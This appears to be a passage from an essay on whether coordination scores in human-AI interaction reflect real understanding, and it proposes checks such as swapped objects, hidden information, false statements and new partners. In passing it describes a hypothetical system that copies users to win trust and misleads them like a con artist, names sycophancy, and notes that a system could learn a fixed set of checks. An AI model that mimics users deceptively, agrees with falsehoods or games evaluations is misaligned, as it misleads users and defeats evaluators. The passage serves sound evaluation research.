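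Developers of companion chatbots have assumed that a bot that imitates a user's style will seem more attuned to the user. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) points out that developers can tune an algorithm to reach a given level of measured synchrony, but this doesn't guarantee that users will feel the bot has adapted to them. Users may find a constantly changing style unstable.

The evidence that mimicry makes people easier to persuade or more likely to like the mimic is also mixed. In *Digital chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005), a virtual agent presented an argument while either copying the listener's head movements after four seconds or replaying another person's. It was more persuasive and made a better impression when it copied the listener, although it did so indiscriminately.

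Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, ran two experiments with avatars that copied people's head and upper-body movements. In the first, 50 people felt slightly more rapport with the copying avatar than with one that didn't copy them, but trusted it no more. In the second, preregistered experiment, 40 people each met four avatars. Copying had no significant effect on rapport, liking or trust, or on how often people followed an avatar's advice in a maze. This experiment had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first experiment's effect on rapport.

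Both experiments left out the people who noticed the copying. When the delay was one second, 11 of 36 people noticed, compared with 1 of 26 when it was three seconds. A system that copied people to gain their trust would risk losing it with anyone who noticed.

It isn't clear whether similar wording works any better. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026), which analyses alignment in scam conversations, notes that researchers don't yet know how alignment at several levels of language combines to affect trust. Blevins and colleagues still expect that human-like adaptation will make users trust models more, even when the models are unreliable for the task.

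Unlike the echo program, a system that did this on purpose might understand a great deal, just as a con artist has to know what the victim believes and wants. But the con artist and the victim lack *shared* understanding, because the victim is wrong about what they are doing together. Such a system could follow every change in the task and still mislead its partner, so tests of its competence wouldn't reveal the deception.

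### Is coordinating well enough the same as understanding?

Someone might object that a system which coordinates well enough understands in every sense that matters. By the operational definition, there seems to be nothing left to look for once a system's actions suit the situation. The theory of interactive team cognition lends this objection some support. *Interaction Flexibility in Artificial Agents Teaming with Humans* (Nalepka, Gregory-Dunsmore et al., 2021) describes the theory as holding that a team's decisions emerge from the ongoing interaction between its members. On that view, measuring the interaction comes close to measuring the team's thinking.

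For some tasks, the objection is right. A metronome doesn't need to understand the music to keep musicians together. Kelso and colleagues' unresponsive program was similarly adequate for someone who only wanted to keep a slow, steady rhythm.

For other tasks, the answer depends on what "well enough" means. If it means a high score in the session so far, the echo program coordinates well enough, and it clearly doesn't understand. If it also requires the system to act suitably when the situation changes, the objection is much more plausible. But then the score isn't enough to answer the question, because the relevant changes may not have happened yet. An observer has to make these changes and see what the system does. Four changes are particularly useful.

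Immediately after the objects change, the better partner can have the lower overlap score. Suppose a pair has shortened "deep rounded bucket" to "bucket", and the experimenter then replaces one of the other baskets with a second bucket. A director who understands the task will add a word or two to distinguish the buckets, which lowers the overlap with the previous description. The echo program repeats "bucket" and keeps its perfect score, but the matcher has to guess which one to pick.

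Vaduguru and colleagues faced a version of this problem when training their listener model. Each picture had a letter, and the model could have answered "B" without looking at the pictures, simply because a similar description had gone with B before. They showed the pictures again in a new order before each guess, so that remembering a letter was no longer enough. Accuracy was poor until they trained the model on this format, but that doesn't prove it had been relying on the letters, since the unfamiliar format may have confused it.

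The experimenter can give the AI private information, such as a number on each basket that its partner can't see. A description like "number seven" is then accurate but useless to the partner. This check suits language models because their copying mechanisms work on anything in the context, whether or not the partner has seen it. The same check works for gaze. If only the AI's screen shows where the target is, an AI that understands the task should look there first and let the person follow, which a program that only follows the person's gaze can't do.

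The partner **makes a false statement**, confidently saying that the bucket has a cat's face on its lid. An echo program repeats this, while a respondent who knows the baskets should object or ask a question. Either response interrupts the smooth exchange that raises a coordination score. Failure here is harder to interpret than with the other changes, because a model may recognise the mistake and agree anyway, which researchers call sycophancy. But if a model agrees whether or not the statement is true, its agreement isn't evidence of understanding.

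When a new partner joins halfway through, the director should go back to the long description, because the new partner has never heard it. Hua and colleagues use the term "faux conventionalization" for a model using a short phrase the first time it mentions something, and they included training examples to prevent this. A harder test would be to replace the partner but leave the old conversation in the model's context, so that the thing has been mentioned before, but not to this person.

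Testing agents with new partners can reveal differences in how well they coordinate. In an experiment by Nalepka and colleagues, 42 people played a cooking game with two artificial agents. One agent had trained with a similar agent, and the other with a model that imitated human players. People served an average of 7.57 soups with the first agent and 10.29 with the second.

Yet determinism was higher with the less successful agent, at 73% compared with 66%, partly because both players stood still more often. When the researchers excluded those moments, it was still higher with that agent, at 79% compared with 73%. Treating regular patterns as a sign of good coordination would therefore have favored the less successful agent.

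### What the checks cost

No single check suits every measure, so the table pairs each measure with the check that best distinguishes real understanding from the easiest way to inflate the score.

| Measure | What can raise it without understanding | Check that exposes this | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Repeating earlier descriptions | Swap the referent so that the old phrase no longer fits | An answer key and several swaps per pair |
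| Shorter descriptions | Dropping words regardless of the listener | Bring in a partner who hasn't heard the long version | Another person, and time to explain things again |
| Overlap in sentence structure | Longer replies with more varied grammar | Compare with unrelated turns and hold structure constant, then add a false statement | Only computing time for the comparisons, but a deception for the statement |
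| Gaze match | Following the partner's gaze | Show the target only to the AI | Separate displays and a task under the experimenter's control |
| Movement synchrony | Copying movements or keeping a steady rhythm | Change which object or step comes next | Interrupted work, and a risk of injury with a robot |
| Determinism | Standing still, moving less or confirming every message | Change the partner and leave out idle moments | Several sessions with different people |

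Physiology and brain activity aren't in the table because an AI has neither. It could display an artificial pulse that followed the user's, but that would only be one more copied signal.

The comparisons with unrelated turns take by far the least work, since they need only existing transcripts. They can show that a score is inflated, as they did for the tuned models, but not that a system understands. The other checks require someone to intervene and to know the right response, which makes coordination measures much less appealing.

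Each pair also needs more than one change. If a swapped basket leaves two candidates, a matcher who guesses is right half the time. Guessing would produce five correct choices in a row about 3% of the time, so an evaluator would want at least five swaps. With four equally likely candidates, three swaps would be enough, because guessing gets all three right less than 2% of the time.

False statements are the hardest to use in real work because a colleague who doesn't know about the test might act on one, or it could end up in a shared document. An experimenter can avoid deceiving anyone by playing the human partner, but the results are then less informative about the pair who normally work together. It might be more practical to run the checks before people start using a system and again after each update.

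Optimisation could eventually undermine the checks as well. If developers trained a system on a fixed set of swaps and false statements, it could learn the expected responses to those cases and little else. Evaluators can make this much harder by choosing new objects, partners and errors after training. A system that still responded correctly would satisfy the operational definition of understanding across a wide range of situations, and the objection would then be strong.
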